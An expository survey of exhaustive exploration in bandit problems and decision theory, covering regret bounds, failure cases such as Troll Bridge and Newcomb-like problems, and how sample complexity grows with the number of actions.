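# Trying every action first: exhaustive exploration by agents that do not know their action set

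## The strategy and the problem it answers

Exhaustive exploration is a rule for an agent that can tell good results from bad ones but does not know which result each action leads to. The agent tries every action once, records the results, and then repeats the action that did best. Statisticians, decision theorists and computer scientists have studied rules of this kind. This one is among the simplest because it needs only a list of actions and a record of results, with no theory of the situation.

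Picture a person at a control panel with six unlabelled buttons and a counter. Each press adds some number of points to the counter, and the person wants points. With nothing else to go on, the person presses the six buttons in turn and writes down 3, 5, 0, 9, 5 and 2. Every press after that goes to the fourth button. As a procedure:

```
while an untried action remains:
    take it and record the outcome
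from then on:
    repeat the action with the best recorded outcome
```

Almost every word of this needs pinning down before anyone can say whether it is a good rule.

### The terms

A *consequentialist agent* ranks actions only by the outcomes it expects from them. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, says that such an agent must forecast where an action leads and prefer some outcomes to others. In the entry's example, people go to the airport because they want to be in Oxford later, not because they like airports. The person at the panel has the preference (more points) but lacks the forecasts. Pressing every button once supplies a crude forecast for each, which is that it will do what it did last time.

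Arbital calls a system *pseudoconsequentialist* if it behaves as if it were steering towards a result but has no model of the world and only repeats what worked before, like a rat running a maze it has learned. This works as long as the maze doesn't change. Arbital's example of how it fails is natural selection, which shaped human bodies for reproduction in a world without birth control and did not adjust at once when birth control appeared. The second half of the procedure above has the same weakness, because a record of past payoffs becomes less reliable when the panel changes.

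The *action set* is all the actions the agent could take in a situation, whether or not it knows of them. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) distinguishes it from the far larger space of things somebody might conceivably do. For a video game, the larger space includes every combination of key presses, mouse movements and eye movements in front of the webcam, while the action set includes only the few that appreciably affect the game.

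A *payoff* is the number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent, here the points per press. The *horizon* is the number of choices the agent will make, or cares about. *Regret* is the payoff lost compared with taking the best action from the start. Following Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, write $T$ for the horizon, $\mu_a$ for the average payoff of action $a$, and $A_t$ for the action the agent takes at step $t$. Regret is then

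$$R(T) = T \max_a \mu_a - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_{A_t}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value, needed because luck may influence which actions the agent picks.

Pressing the panel's fourth button a hundred times would earn 900 points. Someone who tries every button first earns 24 points from the first six presses and 846 from the other ninety-four, for a total of 870 and a regret of 30. The regret would still be 30 after a thousand presses, because all of the loss comes in the first six. Someone who pressed the first button, saw a 3 and stayed with it would earn 300 points in a hundred presses, a regret of 600 that grows by 6 with each further press. Over only three presses, though, staying with the first button earns 9 points, while trying a new button each time earns 8.

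The last term is *state*, the part of the agent's situation that its actions can change and that affects what later actions do. If the third button switched the panel into a mode where the fourth gave no reward, the panel would have two states, and a single column of six numbers would no longer describe it. The standard model for such situations is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each move from one state to another under each action, and a reward for each such move. The panel as first described has only one state. Mathematicians call a one-state problem a *bandit problem*, after the slot machine, and call its actions *arms*.

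### Three kinds of ignorance

The person at the panel can see every button but does not know what any of them does. The obvious remedy for this ignorance of effects is to try each button. Much of the theory of learning by trial deals only with this kind of ignorance. *Embedded Agents* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) describes Alexei, who plays a video game, seeing it only through the screen and affecting it only through the controller. Alexei may not know what a given button does, but he can reach all of them.

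Now suppose that holding down the second and fifth buttons together earns 50 points, but the person has never thought of doing this. The combination belongs to the action set but is missing from the person's list. Halpern and colleagues describe a first-time player in the same position, who thinks the game consists of pressing arrow keys and does not know that the webcam is tracking eye movements. The procedure offers no help to an agent that does not know an action exists. It continues "while an untried action remains", but the person can check only the list, so they will stop after trying everything on it unless they discover the combination first.

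An agent may also not know how many actions there are, which affects when it should stop looking. Somebody who has found five actions may have found them all, in which case further searching wastes time, or there may be a sixth worth more than the other five together. Knowing how many actions there are is different from knowing what they are. A mathematician may know that the only valuable move still missing is a proof that P ≠ NP (a famous open conjecture in computer science), and know roughly how much the proof would be worth, but still not have it. Halpern and colleagues show that an agent can know that one action remains undiscovered, and what reward it would bring, and still never learn to do nearly as well as that action would allow.

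They set aside the agent that does not suspect anything is missing, reasoning that it can only ignore actions it has never thought of. Such an agent tries every action on its list and then stops exploring. Its records don't show that any action is missing, so it can't tell this outcome from success.

### Exploring and exploiting

The textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation* gives the usual definitions. An agent *exploits* when it takes the action it currently rates best, and it *explores* when it takes a different one to improve its estimates. A single action can do both only by luck. Exhaustive exploration deals with this conflict by doing all the exploring before any exploiting.

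Other rules mix the two. Under ε-greedy, the agent takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one in a fixed fraction ε of its choices. On the panel, with ε at one tenth, a person who starts out preferring the 3-point button has a one-in-sixty chance per press of hitting the 9. Finding the 9 therefore takes sixty presses on average, while a complete pass finds it in six at most. After the person has found the 9, the random presses continue and reduce the average score per press by half a point, unless the person lowers ε over time, as the textbook suggests.

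An agent that never explores can stay with a poor action forever, even if its beliefs about that action are correct. The person content with 3 points is right that the first button gives 3 points, but has no information about the other buttons and gets none by pressing the first one again.

When rewards vary by chance, an agent that has tried every action can still settle on a worse one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that gets an unlucky early result from the best action, so it always picks a mediocre one instead and the best is "starved of data". *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives an example in which an agent takes each action once, then chooses whichever has the best average so far, and gets stuck on the wrong action with probability one quarter. The same probability arises with two buttons if one always gives ½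 and the other gives 1 three times in four and 0 otherwise. The second button is better on average, but one time in four its first press gives 0. The agent then presses only the first button, and loses an average of a quarter of a point per press. Updating the averages doesn't help, because the better button's average can rise only if the agent presses it. Updating can even make the agent abandon the better button after a first success, since two failures would then lower its average to one third.

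Trying each action a few more times makes the accident rarer, but *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that no number of tries fixed in advance removes it. When every reward is 0 or 1, the best action may yield only zeros in its initial tries while a worse one yields at least one success. That success stays in the count, so the worse action's average never falls back to 0. The best action's average stays at 0 because the agent never takes it again. For an action that succeeds three times in four, five zeros in a row come up about once in a thousand runs. In such a run the agent keeps choosing worse actions until the end, so the expected regret still grows in proportion to the horizon.

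*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports the same failure, with arms discarded for ever after a first payoff of 0, but it also collects results in which a purely greedy agent, one that never explores on purpose, does well. When there are many arms, the agent gets "free" exploration because each poor payoff pushes it on to another arm, and it is likely to settle on a good one.

### What the agent expects of an untried action

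The procedure requires the agent to press every button. Without this rule, a consequentialist agent would press an untried button only if it expected to gain something, so the buttons it tried would depend on what it expected them to do.

A person with the six steady buttons could always press the one with the highest expected payoff, using the recorded payoff for a button already pressed and a fixed guess for any other. With a guess of 10, every unpressed button ranks above every pressed one, so the person explores exhaustively without being told to, pressing all six before repeating any, and then keeps pressing the one with a payoff of 9. With a guess of 4, the person gets 3 from the first button, moves to the second, gets 5, and stays there. With a guess of 0, the person keeps pressing the first button.

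Researchers call the high guess *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. Among rules with no separate exploring phase, it is the most similar to trying every action first. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization* (2013) uses a high starting estimate to encourage a learner to select actions it has not tried. RMAX, a learning algorithm that Halpern and colleagues build on, applies the idea more thoroughly. Until the agent has taken an action often enough in a given state, its model treats that action as leading to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward forever. *Exploration and Exploitation* notes that in problems with many states, an agent using optimistic estimates can keep rating an action highly for a long time without evidence, because one optimistic estimate keeps another high.

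Pessimistic beliefs can be just as hard to correct. The forum post *Musings on Exploration* recalls a result by Leike and Hutter about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that weighs all computable environments at once. If AIXI's *prior*, the probabilities it starts with, strongly favours a world in which any departure from one particular string of actions leads to hell, AIXI will perform that string. It makes no calculation error, but it never collects the evidence that would change its beliefs, because it expects the attempt to lead to hell.

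The closest strategy in bandit theory is *explore-then-commit*, in which the agent tries every arm for a set period and then keeps to the one with the best average. Trying each action once is its smallest case. *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025) traces explore-then-commit to a scheme Herbert Robbins published in 1952, though Robbins spread the compulsory trials through the whole run instead of putting them all at the start. Garivier and colleagues take the name from Perchet and colleagues, who used it in 2015. Many people facing an unfamiliar panel would try everything once and keep the best, so it seems unlikely that anyone had to invent the strategy.

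People disagree about whether a well-informed agent needs to explore so thoroughly. *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* is about agents meant to do well eventually in any computable environment. In the forum discussion of the paper, one participant concludes that even a weak guarantee of this kind is too strong, since the agent "has to try everything once". Another replies that real agents already know a good deal, for instance that the laws of physics will not change tomorrow, and so can get optimal results without "exhaustive exploration". That seems right, though it doesn't apply to the person at the unlabelled panel, who has no such knowledge.

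Whether that person should start pressing depends on three things. The first is when the rule is sound, so that one press of each button gives enough information. The second is what the rule assumes, especially about buttons missing from the list and buttons whose effects no later press can undo. The third is how much work the rule requires if the panel turns out to have six thousand buttons instead of six.

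## When trying every action once is sound

The person at the six-button panel lost 30 points while trying the buttons and nothing after that. The same accounting works in any situation that meets five conditions:

- the list of actions is finite and complete;
- each action gives the same payoff every time;
- the agent can face the same choice again and again;
- no action costs more than some fixed amount;
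- the horizon is much longer than the list.

A sixth condition is that an action must do the same thing when the agent tries it as an experiment as when the agent chooses it in earnest. This condition usually goes unstated because ordinary panels satisfy it.

### Why the rule works

Let $K$ be the number of actions and $\mu^*$ the highest of the payoffs $\mu_a$. After $K$ choices the agent has a correct payoff on record for every action, so the action with the best record is the best action. From then on the agent loses nothing. All its losses fall in the first $K$ choices, when it takes each action exactly once, so for any horizon $T \ge K$

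$$R(T) = \sum_{a} (\mu^* - \mu_a) \le (K-1)\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best payoff and the worst. The factor is $K-1$ because one of the $K$ trials is of the best action itself and costs nothing. For the panel the bound is 5 × 9 = 45 points, and the actual regret is 30.

The bound on total loss does not depend on the horizon $T$, so the average loss per choice is at most $(K-1)\Delta/T$, which shrinks as the agent makes more choices. In the panel example, this limit falls to a tenth of a point per press after 300 presses.

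### What an agent risks by skipping an action

Suppose the person presses every button except the fourth, sees 3, 5, 0, 5 and 2, and settles on a button that gives 5 points. Now compare two panels that match on those five buttons, but where the fourth gives 1 point on the first panel and 9 on the second. The person sees the same results on both panels and so behaves the same way. On the second panel, every later press gives 4 points fewer than the fourth button would.

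The argument works for any rule. If an agent never takes some action in one environment, it never takes it in a second environment that differs only in that action's reward. If the skipped action's reward in the second environment is $g$ higher than the best of the others, the agent loses at least $gT$ there. The argument also covers agents that choose at random. An agent that skips the action with probability $q$ in the first environment skips it with the same probability in the second, so its expected loss there is at least $qgT$.

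A cleverer fixed order does not improve the guarantee either. Suppose payoffs can lie anywhere between 0 and $\Delta$. Whatever the order, the agent reaches the last untried action at its $K$th choice or later. If that action yields $\Delta$ and all the others yield 0, the agent has already lost $\Delta$ at least $K-1$ times, which matches the bound for exhaustive exploration.

This argument is about the worst case. Someone with good reason to think the fourth button is dull may lose little on average by not pressing it, but that reason has to come from a prior, because the other five buttons provide no evidence about the fourth.

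### An example with ten actions

If ten actions give rewards of 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, an agent that tries each one once gets a total of 4.5, then gets 0.9 on every later choice by repeating the best action. An agent that picks at random every time averages 0.45 per choice.

| Choices | Exhaustive exploration | Random choice (average) | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
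| 20 | 13.5 | 9 | 18 |
| 100 | 85.5 | 45 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 895.5 | 450 | 900 |

Over 100 choices, the strategy earns 95% of the maximum. Over ten, it does no better than choosing at random, because the agent has no choices left by the time it knows which action is best. The regret is 4.5 in every row.

### Dropping the conditions one at a time

Trying every action once is sound only if the list of actions is finite. Suppose there are infinitely many actions, and the first gives a reward of 0.5 while the rest give nothing. An agent that tries every action before repeating any will never return to the first, so its total reward is 0.5. Making it stop exploring at some point would help here, but *Exploration Unbound* (2024) describes an environment in which any policy that ever stops exploring is provably not optimal. Exploring all the time isn't optimal there either, so the agent has to mix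 exploring and exploiting at random. The paper conjectures that exploration should not taper off even as the horizon grows without limit.

The list of actions must be complete. Suppose someone tries each of six buttons on its own and settles on the one that gives 9 points. If pressing the second and fifth buttons together gives 50 points, that person misses 41 points per press. The proof still holds for the actions on the list.

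**Each action must give the same payoff every time.** Random payoffs are the familiar exception, and they make one trial per action too few. Payoffs can also change without any randomness. If a button gives 9 on its first press and 1 on every later press, an agent that tries each button once can settle on it because of the 9 and then get only 1 each time.

The order of the trials can also mislead the agent. Suppose one button gives a reward of 5 and another gives 6, but rewards double on odd-numbered presses. An agent that tries the buttons in that order sees 10 and then 6, so it settles on the worse button. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) point out that for every deterministic schedule for testing competing decision rules, some environment biases the comparison. Testing at random times removes the bias in the long run, provided the environment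 cannot anticipate the random draws.

Sometimes no amount of testing helps. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes two arms and an unknown, possibly hostile mechanism that changes their chances of paying out at every step. The first arm's chance stays between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's stays between 0.4 and 0.8. The paper's agent compares worst cases, so it always pulls the second arm. It would not switch even if the first arm did better for a long time, because the mechanism might lower that arm's chance after the switch.

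**Bounded losses.** If one button deducts a million points, the regret bound still holds, but the agent would need a very long horizon to make its average loss small. Worse, some losses make recovery impossible.

A single trial can also miss a rare loss. In another test by Aryal and colleagues, two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and in "risky" worlds the better arm occasionally gives a loss of 1,000. An agent that tries each arm once will usually miss the danger. When 99% of worlds were risky, a learner that assumed only 1% were and always took the best-looking arm hit the large loss in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the agent that planned for the worst case. When 99% of worlds were safe, that agent's caution led to a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a learner with the correct prior.

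**Choices that can be repeated.** An agent with only one choice can't try every action. *You Only Get One Shot*, a forum post about embedded agents (agents that are part of the world they act on), suggests that everyone is in this position. It treats the "actor-moment" as more basic than the lasting agent, and each actor-moment gets only one action. On this view, the person who presses the first button and the person who later collects the 9s are different actors, so any loss from exploring falls on the first, while the second benefits from what was learned.

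The post calls itself an intuition pump to be used with caution, and grants that the picture of a lasting agent is often approximately true. The approximation is very good at the panel, because the notes survive between presses and each presser wants the same points. The objection matters more when a trial would change the agent's memory or aims, or when the situation will never come up again. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* suggests that very capable agents could get around the problem by simulating slightly simpler versions of themselves facing the same choice and learning from the results. Most of the exploring would then happen in the simulations instead of the agent's own life.

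### When an experiment differs from a choice in earnest

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, describes a trial in which a self-driving car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same either way. Careful driving does better in the trial. But when the car goes into wide use with a careful style, other drivers find out and start cutting it off, which makes journeys much longer and removes some of the safety benefit. The trial correctly measured careful driving, but only for a car that other drivers didn't expect to be careful.

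Trials can mislead even when nobody predicts anything, if some hidden factor influences both what the agent is inclined to do and how well it turns out. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a casino whose machines analyse the gamblers' behaviour. In a simple version with two machines, each pays 0 to a gambler who was drawn to it and 1 to a gambler who was drawn to the other. If a gambler is drawn to each equally often, random trials give both machines an average of ½, so the gambler has no reason to prefer either. Yet the gambler would earn 1 every time by playing the machine they were not drawn to. Skalnes (2022), in *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward*, studies rules that take the agent's natural inclination as an input. To learn such a rule, the gambler has to write down before each trial which machine they are drawn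 to, and then record which one they used.

### Troll Bridge

In the clearest example, which comes from decision theory, an agent can stay on its side of a bridge for a payoff of 0.5 or cross for a payoff of 1. A troll watches the agent's reasoning and blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses to explore, making the payoff 0.

An agent that follows the exhaustive rule stays once and gets 0.5. It then crosses only because it hasn't tried crossing, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Staying now has the better result, so the agent stays from then on. Over 100 choices it earns 49.5, while an agent that always crossed for reasons other than exploration would earn 100. The rule fails here even though the list of actions is complete, the losses are small, chance plays no part, and the horizon can be any length. More trials of crossing wouldn't help, because each would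 be an exploration step and the troll would blow up the bridge again.

*Musings on Exploration* shows how to adapt the troll to most other bandit algorithms. The troll acts whenever an agent that explores at random randomises, or when the bonus is large for an agent that adds a bonus for the information an action would bring. The post at first exempts Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and does whatever would be best if that hypothesis were true. After a commenter objects that this is also randomising, the post's author concedes that a troll could punish any crossing the agent did not rank highest. The author would not be surprised if a human also learned not to cross when the troll's trigger was the thought "I feel like doing something unusual".

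But an agent can get across if it never regards crossing as an experiment. An optimist that guesses 2 for any untried action, much as the person earlier guessed 10 for every unpressed button, crosses because it expects crossing to be best. The bridge holds, so it keeps crossing. On an ordinary panel where every button's reward was below 2, this agent would try them all before repeating any, just as the exhaustive explorer does. *Troll Bridge*, a forum post on the problem, makes the general point that whether simple trial-and-error learners cross depends on how good they initially expect crossing to be. No learner could succeed if the troll also counted optimism as exploration, or demanded a record of successful crossings before allowing any. The post treats that version as of little interest, since a learner whose every crossing fails is right to stop.

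The post is mainly about agents that reason logically about themselves. In its version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The agent also has a special rule that makes it take any action it can prove it will not take, so that it can always reason about its alternatives. The agent can then reason that if it crossed despite a proof that crossing ends badly, it could only be doing so through unsound logic or the special rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if there were a proof that crossing ends badly, crossing would end badly. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, lets the agent turn this argument into a proof that crossing ends badly, so it refuses to cross, even if the explosion would do it almost no harm.

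Experience doesn't protect such an agent. The post considers one built on a logical inductor, a method for assigning probabilities to statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. This agent might cross safely for a long time and then stop when it finds the proof. *passing troll bridge* offers a modified inductor that probably keeps crossing, though one step of the argument is a conjecture about gamblers going broke, and the author calls the construction "horribly hacky". *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* treats the problem as less puzzling. If an agent may hold its own view of what would happen under actions it doesn't take, subject only to some coherence constraints, then it can still cross after proving that crossing ends badly. The argument fails at that step.

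*Musings on Exploration* calls the problem unfair. Randomised trials are how anyone learns what causes what, and the troll punishes agents for running them, so on this view nobody should demand good results there. This is a reasonable complaint about the troll, but the self-driving car shows that a milder form of the same problem can arise without one.

### Making exploration predictable

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains why agents of this kind explore. Such an agent may always take $5 over $10 because it falsely believes that taking the $10 would turn out badly, and so never learn that it is wrong. If it takes each action at random now and then, it soon learns to take the $10 nearly always.

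The fix creates a new problem. The agent now takes some actions because they look best and others because the exploration rule fired, and other people may be able to predict only the first kind. Suppose the agent gets an extra $100 whenever a predictor expects it to take the $5 (the post has a bonus of this kind but gives no figure), and the predictor cannot tell when the agent will explore. While the agent usually takes the $5, it earns $105 a round. When it occasionally tries the $10, it earns $110, because the predictor still expected the $5. The agent switches to the $10, the predictor comes to expect the $10, and the agent now earns $10 a round. Trying the $5 again earns only $5, so the agent does not switch back. Each trial measured its payoff accurately, but acting on the results reduced the agent's earnings by $95 a round.

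*Predictable Exploration* proposes letting other parties predict the agent's experiments, so that the agent learns what happens when it reliably takes an action. Trying a list of actions in a fixed order is already predictable in this way. If the predictor foresees every trial, the agent gets $105 from trying the $5 and $10 from trying the $10, so it settles on the $5.

The post raises two problems with its own proposal. First, an agent that can predict its own experiments knows which action it will take, so its estimates for the other actions may again be undefined or worthless. This need not be a problem for an agent that only records payoffs. Second, other players can exploit a predictable agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If the other player sees that the agent is about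 to cooperate, they can defect, and the agent learns from its trials to defect as well.

The suggested remedy is to try policies (rules for responding to the situation) instead of single actions. One such policy, NicerBot, estimates how likely the other player is to cooperate, then cooperates with a slightly higher probability. An opponent who predicts this policy has a reason to cooperate, so the trial might go well and the agent might adopt it. But some opponents would defect anyway. A shrewd one would realise that its responses are teaching the agent what to do, and would hold out for a more generous policy.

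For the first problem, the post suggests that the agent choose its policy at an earlier stage of its reasoning, before it can predict its experiments, although other players who have thought for longer can predict them. The agent then carries out the policy at a later stage, when it is better informed. It is difficult to decide how early the first stage should be, and the post suggests only the earliest one at which the agent can decide sensibly. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* adds that at later stages the agent knows which experiments did not happen, so the original difficulty returns.

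### Is exploration a hack?

In the comments on that last post, one participant calls exploration "a hack" and argues that a good decision theory should manage with the uncertainty an agent naturally has about what it will do before it finishes thinking. Another asks why, in that case, nearly all bandit algorithms explore to avoid underestimating an arm. According to the reply, exploration makes sense in a bandit problem because the agent can use what it learns in later rounds, and the hack is exploring in a one-off problem only to give the agent well-defined beliefs about actions it won't take. The post's author agrees that this is a hack but is happy to rely on exploration for now.

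*Musings on Exploration* similarly objects that an agent with exploration steps maximises expected payoff but abruptly stops doing so on those steps. The author expects a capable agent to remove such steps from itself and to explore only when it expects the information to be worth the payoff it gives up. One commenter doubts this, because an agent that recognised the steps as useful would have reason to keep them.

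The distinction between many rounds and one seems right, and it favours the person at the panel. Trying a button to learn what it does is useful only if more presses follow, so someone with a thousand presses ahead needs no special justification for using six to find the best button.

### Learning in Newcomb-like environments

Bell and colleagues give the most general results on learners whose payoffs depend on what others expect of them. In their model, the payoff depends on both the action and the agent's current policy, which is the probabilities with which it picks each action. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an agent can take a closed box or take both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only the closed box, and nothing otherwise.

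In one of their versions, let $p$ be the probability that the agent takes one box. One-boxing pays 10 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Two-boxing pays 15 with probability $p$ and 5 otherwise, so it is always worth 5 more than one-boxing under the same policy. Yet the policy as a whole earns

$$p \cdot 10p + (1-p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p,$$

which is highest when the agent always takes one box.

Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate the payoff of each action and increasingly take the one with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner's estimates become accurate and its policy converges, the policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that it takes only actions that are best given that policy. The only ratifiable policy here is to always take both boxes, which gives a payoff of 5 instead of the 10 from always taking one. A learner that mostly takes one box gets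 about 15 when it occasionally tries both, so it shifts towards taking both, and its payoff then falls.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, Death goes to the city where he expects to find the agent, and the agent earns 10 by being in the other one. The best policy is to toss a fair coin between Damascus and Aleppo, for an average of 5. An ε-greedy learner always favours one city, so it can't converge to that policy, which is the only ratifiable one. Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which a broad class of learners almost surely never converges, although a ratifiable policy exists. They also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, with a loss ten times as large as the gain from a win. The learners' preferred action kept changing, in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues suspect that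 the cycling never ends but have not proved it.

These results are less damaging to exhaustive exploration than to rules that explore forever. When exploration stops, the theorem requires only that the actions a settled policy still uses be equally good, which is always true of a policy that uses one action. In the version of Newcomb's problem above, an agent that works through its list in a fixed order is certain to take one box on the first round and both on the second. It earns 10 and then 5, so it takes one box from then on. In Death in Damascus, the same agent earns 0 in each city and continues to earn 0. It would earn 5 by tossing a coin, but its list doesn't include that action.

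Regret is a doubtful measure of success in these environments. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a problem in which the first action gives a reward of $\frac14 + \frac{p}{2}$ and the second gives $\frac{p}{4}$ more, where $p$ is the probability of taking the first. Always taking the first gives 0.75, but the second would have given 1, so the regret is 0.25. Always taking the second gives 0.25 with no regret. An agent that minimised regret in this sense would therefore choose the policy with the lowest reward. This problem can't arise on the ordinary panel, because a button's reward does not depend on how likely the person is to press another.

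The learners that Oesterheld and colleagues propose test hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a payoff. They don't compare an action with what another would have earned at the same moment. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to earn, the agent must keep testing it, and may keep rejecting it only if its results fall further and further short of its promises. The agent also must not keep expecting more than it earns on average. If a hypothesis recommends one-boxing and promises what one-boxing reliably delivers, its results never fall short, so the agent ends up expecting at least that much and has to earn it. Such agents learn to one-box, but this is guaranteed only in the long run, and they never finish testing.

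Aryal and colleagues describe an agent that one-boxes in Newcomb's problem by scoring whole policies. With $1 in the open box and a possible $10 in the closed one, it takes only the closed box whenever the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. It knows every payoff and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it has nothing to learn by trying actions.

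## How the cost grows with the number of actions

If the panel has six thousand buttons instead of six, and each button's reward never changes, trying them all once takes six thousand presses. In general, $K$ actions take $K$ trials. Someone with a million presses available would use 0.6% of them this way, while someone with five thousand could not finish. Exploration takes more trials if rewards are random or depend on earlier presses. Knowing that some buttons resemble others can greatly reduce the number of trials.

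### Noisy payoffs

Suppose each press now pays a random amount between 0 and 1, and each button has its own fixed average. The person presses every button $\ell$ times and then keeps to the one with the highest recorded average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, gives a safe value for $\ell$. If $\mu_a$ is a button's true average and $\hat\mu_a$ the recorded one, then for any margin $t$

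$$P(\hat\mu_a - \mu_a \ge t) \le e^{-2\ell t^2},$$

and the same limit holds for a record that is too low by $t$. Take $t = \varepsilon/2$. The chance that one button's record is off by that much in either direction is at most $2e^{-\ell\varepsilon^2/2}$, so the chance that any of the $K$ records is off by that much is at most $K$ times as large. To keep this below a chosen failure probability $\delta$, the person needs

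$$2K e^{-\ell\varepsilon^2/2} \le \delta, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \ell \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}.$$

If every record is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the truth, the button with the highest record is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Its record may be too high by up to $\varepsilon/2$ and the best button's record too low by up to $\varepsilon/2$, so together these errors can hide a gap of at most $\varepsilon$. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, call this method the naive algorithm and use the same argument in their proof.

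For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$ the formula gives:

| Actions | Trials of each | Trials in all |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,097 | 6,582 |
| 10 | 1,199 | 11,990 |
| 1,000 | 2,120 | 2,120,000 |
| 6,000 | 2,478 | 14,868,000 |

The number of trials per button slightly more than doubles between six buttons and six thousand, because $K$ appears only inside the logarithm. The total therefore grows only slightly faster than $K$. Improving precision takes many more additional trials than improving confidence. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples every number in the table, while cutting the failure probability from 5% to 0.5% adds about 38% to the number of trials for ten buttons.

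### Dropping poor actions early

The successive elimination method of Even-Dar and colleagues reduces the number of presses wasted on poor buttons. The person presses each remaining button once per round and drops any whose average is below the highest average by more than a margin, which shrinks over the rounds. A button whose true average is $\Delta_a$ below the best survives for roughly $1/\Delta_a^2$ rounds, apart from a logarithmic factor. A button that is 0.5 below the best therefore takes about a twenty-fifth as many presses as one that is 0.1 below, and most presses go to buttons that are nearly as good as the best.

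Their second method, median elimination, removes the factor $\ln K$. In each round the person presses every remaining button a set number of times and drops the half with the lower averages. The person only has to keep some nearly best button in the upper half, which takes fewer presses than ensuring that the best button comes top.

The first round may lose up to $\varepsilon/4$ in payoff and may fail with probability $\delta/2$. Each later round has three quarters of the previous round's allowance for loss and half its allowance for failure, so over all rounds the losses add up to at most $\varepsilon$ and the failure probabilities to at most $\delta$. The presses per button rise by a factor of about 16/9 from round to round, but the number of buttons halves. Each round thus costs roughly 8/9 as much as the one before, and the total stays proportional to

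$$\frac{K}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

On a real panel, median elimination takes far more presses than the naive method. With a thousand buttons and the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ as in the table, its first round alone takes about 30,600 presses per button, while the naive method needs 2,120 in total for each button. Hassidim, Kupfer and Singer (2020), in *An Optimal Elimination Algorithm for Learning a Best Arm*, calculate that the naive method needs fewer presses for any list of fewer than $2^{1500}$ actions, a number with more than 450 digits. Their own algorithm needs far fewer presses than median elimination. For a fixed $\delta$, its number of presses per action approaches $(2/\varepsilon^2)\ln(1/\delta)$ as the list grows, which is about 600 in this example. Even so, they switch to the naive method when there are fewer than 100,000 actions. Median elimination is now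 used mainly as a component in proofs, for example in *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026), because its growth rate matches the lower bound.

That lower bound comes from *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2004). The argument compares two worlds. In the first, a reference button gives a reward of 1 with probability $\frac12 + \frac\varepsilon2$, and many other buttons give it with probability $\frac12$. The second is the same except that one of the other buttons gives the reward with probability $\frac12 + \varepsilon$. A reliable agent must choose the reference button in the first world and the exceptional button in the second. If it presses the exceptional button fewer than $(c/\varepsilon^2)\ln(1/\delta)$ times, for some constant $c$, the records from the two worlds look so alike that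 it picks the reference button in the second world with probability above $\delta$. Any of the other buttons might be the exception, so the agent must press each of them that often.

This is the noisy counterpart of the earlier argument against skipping an action, and it applies however the agent chooses its next trial. Knowing the payoffs in advance helps surprisingly little. Mannor and Tsitsiklis also consider an agent that knows the full list of average payoffs but not which button has which. The average number of trials it needs is still of order $(K + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, so greater confidence requires fewer extra trials than it would without the list, but the total still grows with $K$.

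Researchers describe these bounds as matching because they grow at the same rate. Hassidim and colleagues point out that the best proven upper and lower bounds had previously differed by a factor of more than 300,000.

### What the trials cost in payoff

A count of trials ignores what the agent earns during them. For regret, suppose an agent tries each of $K$ actions $m$ times and then commits. The trials lose at most $Km$. The action it commits to may fall short of the best by something like $\sqrt{\ln T/m}$, and that shortfall recurs for the rest of the horizon $T$. Leaving out constants,

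$$R(T) \approx Km + T\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{m}}.$$

More trials increase the first term and reduce the second. The two balance when $m$ is about $(T/K)^{2/3}(\ln T)^{1/3}$, which gives a regret of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}(\ln T)^{1/3}$. *Combinatorial Stochastic-Greedy Bandit* (2023) balances the same two losses for an agent that chooses sets of items, and the agent's regret also grows as $T^{2/3}$.

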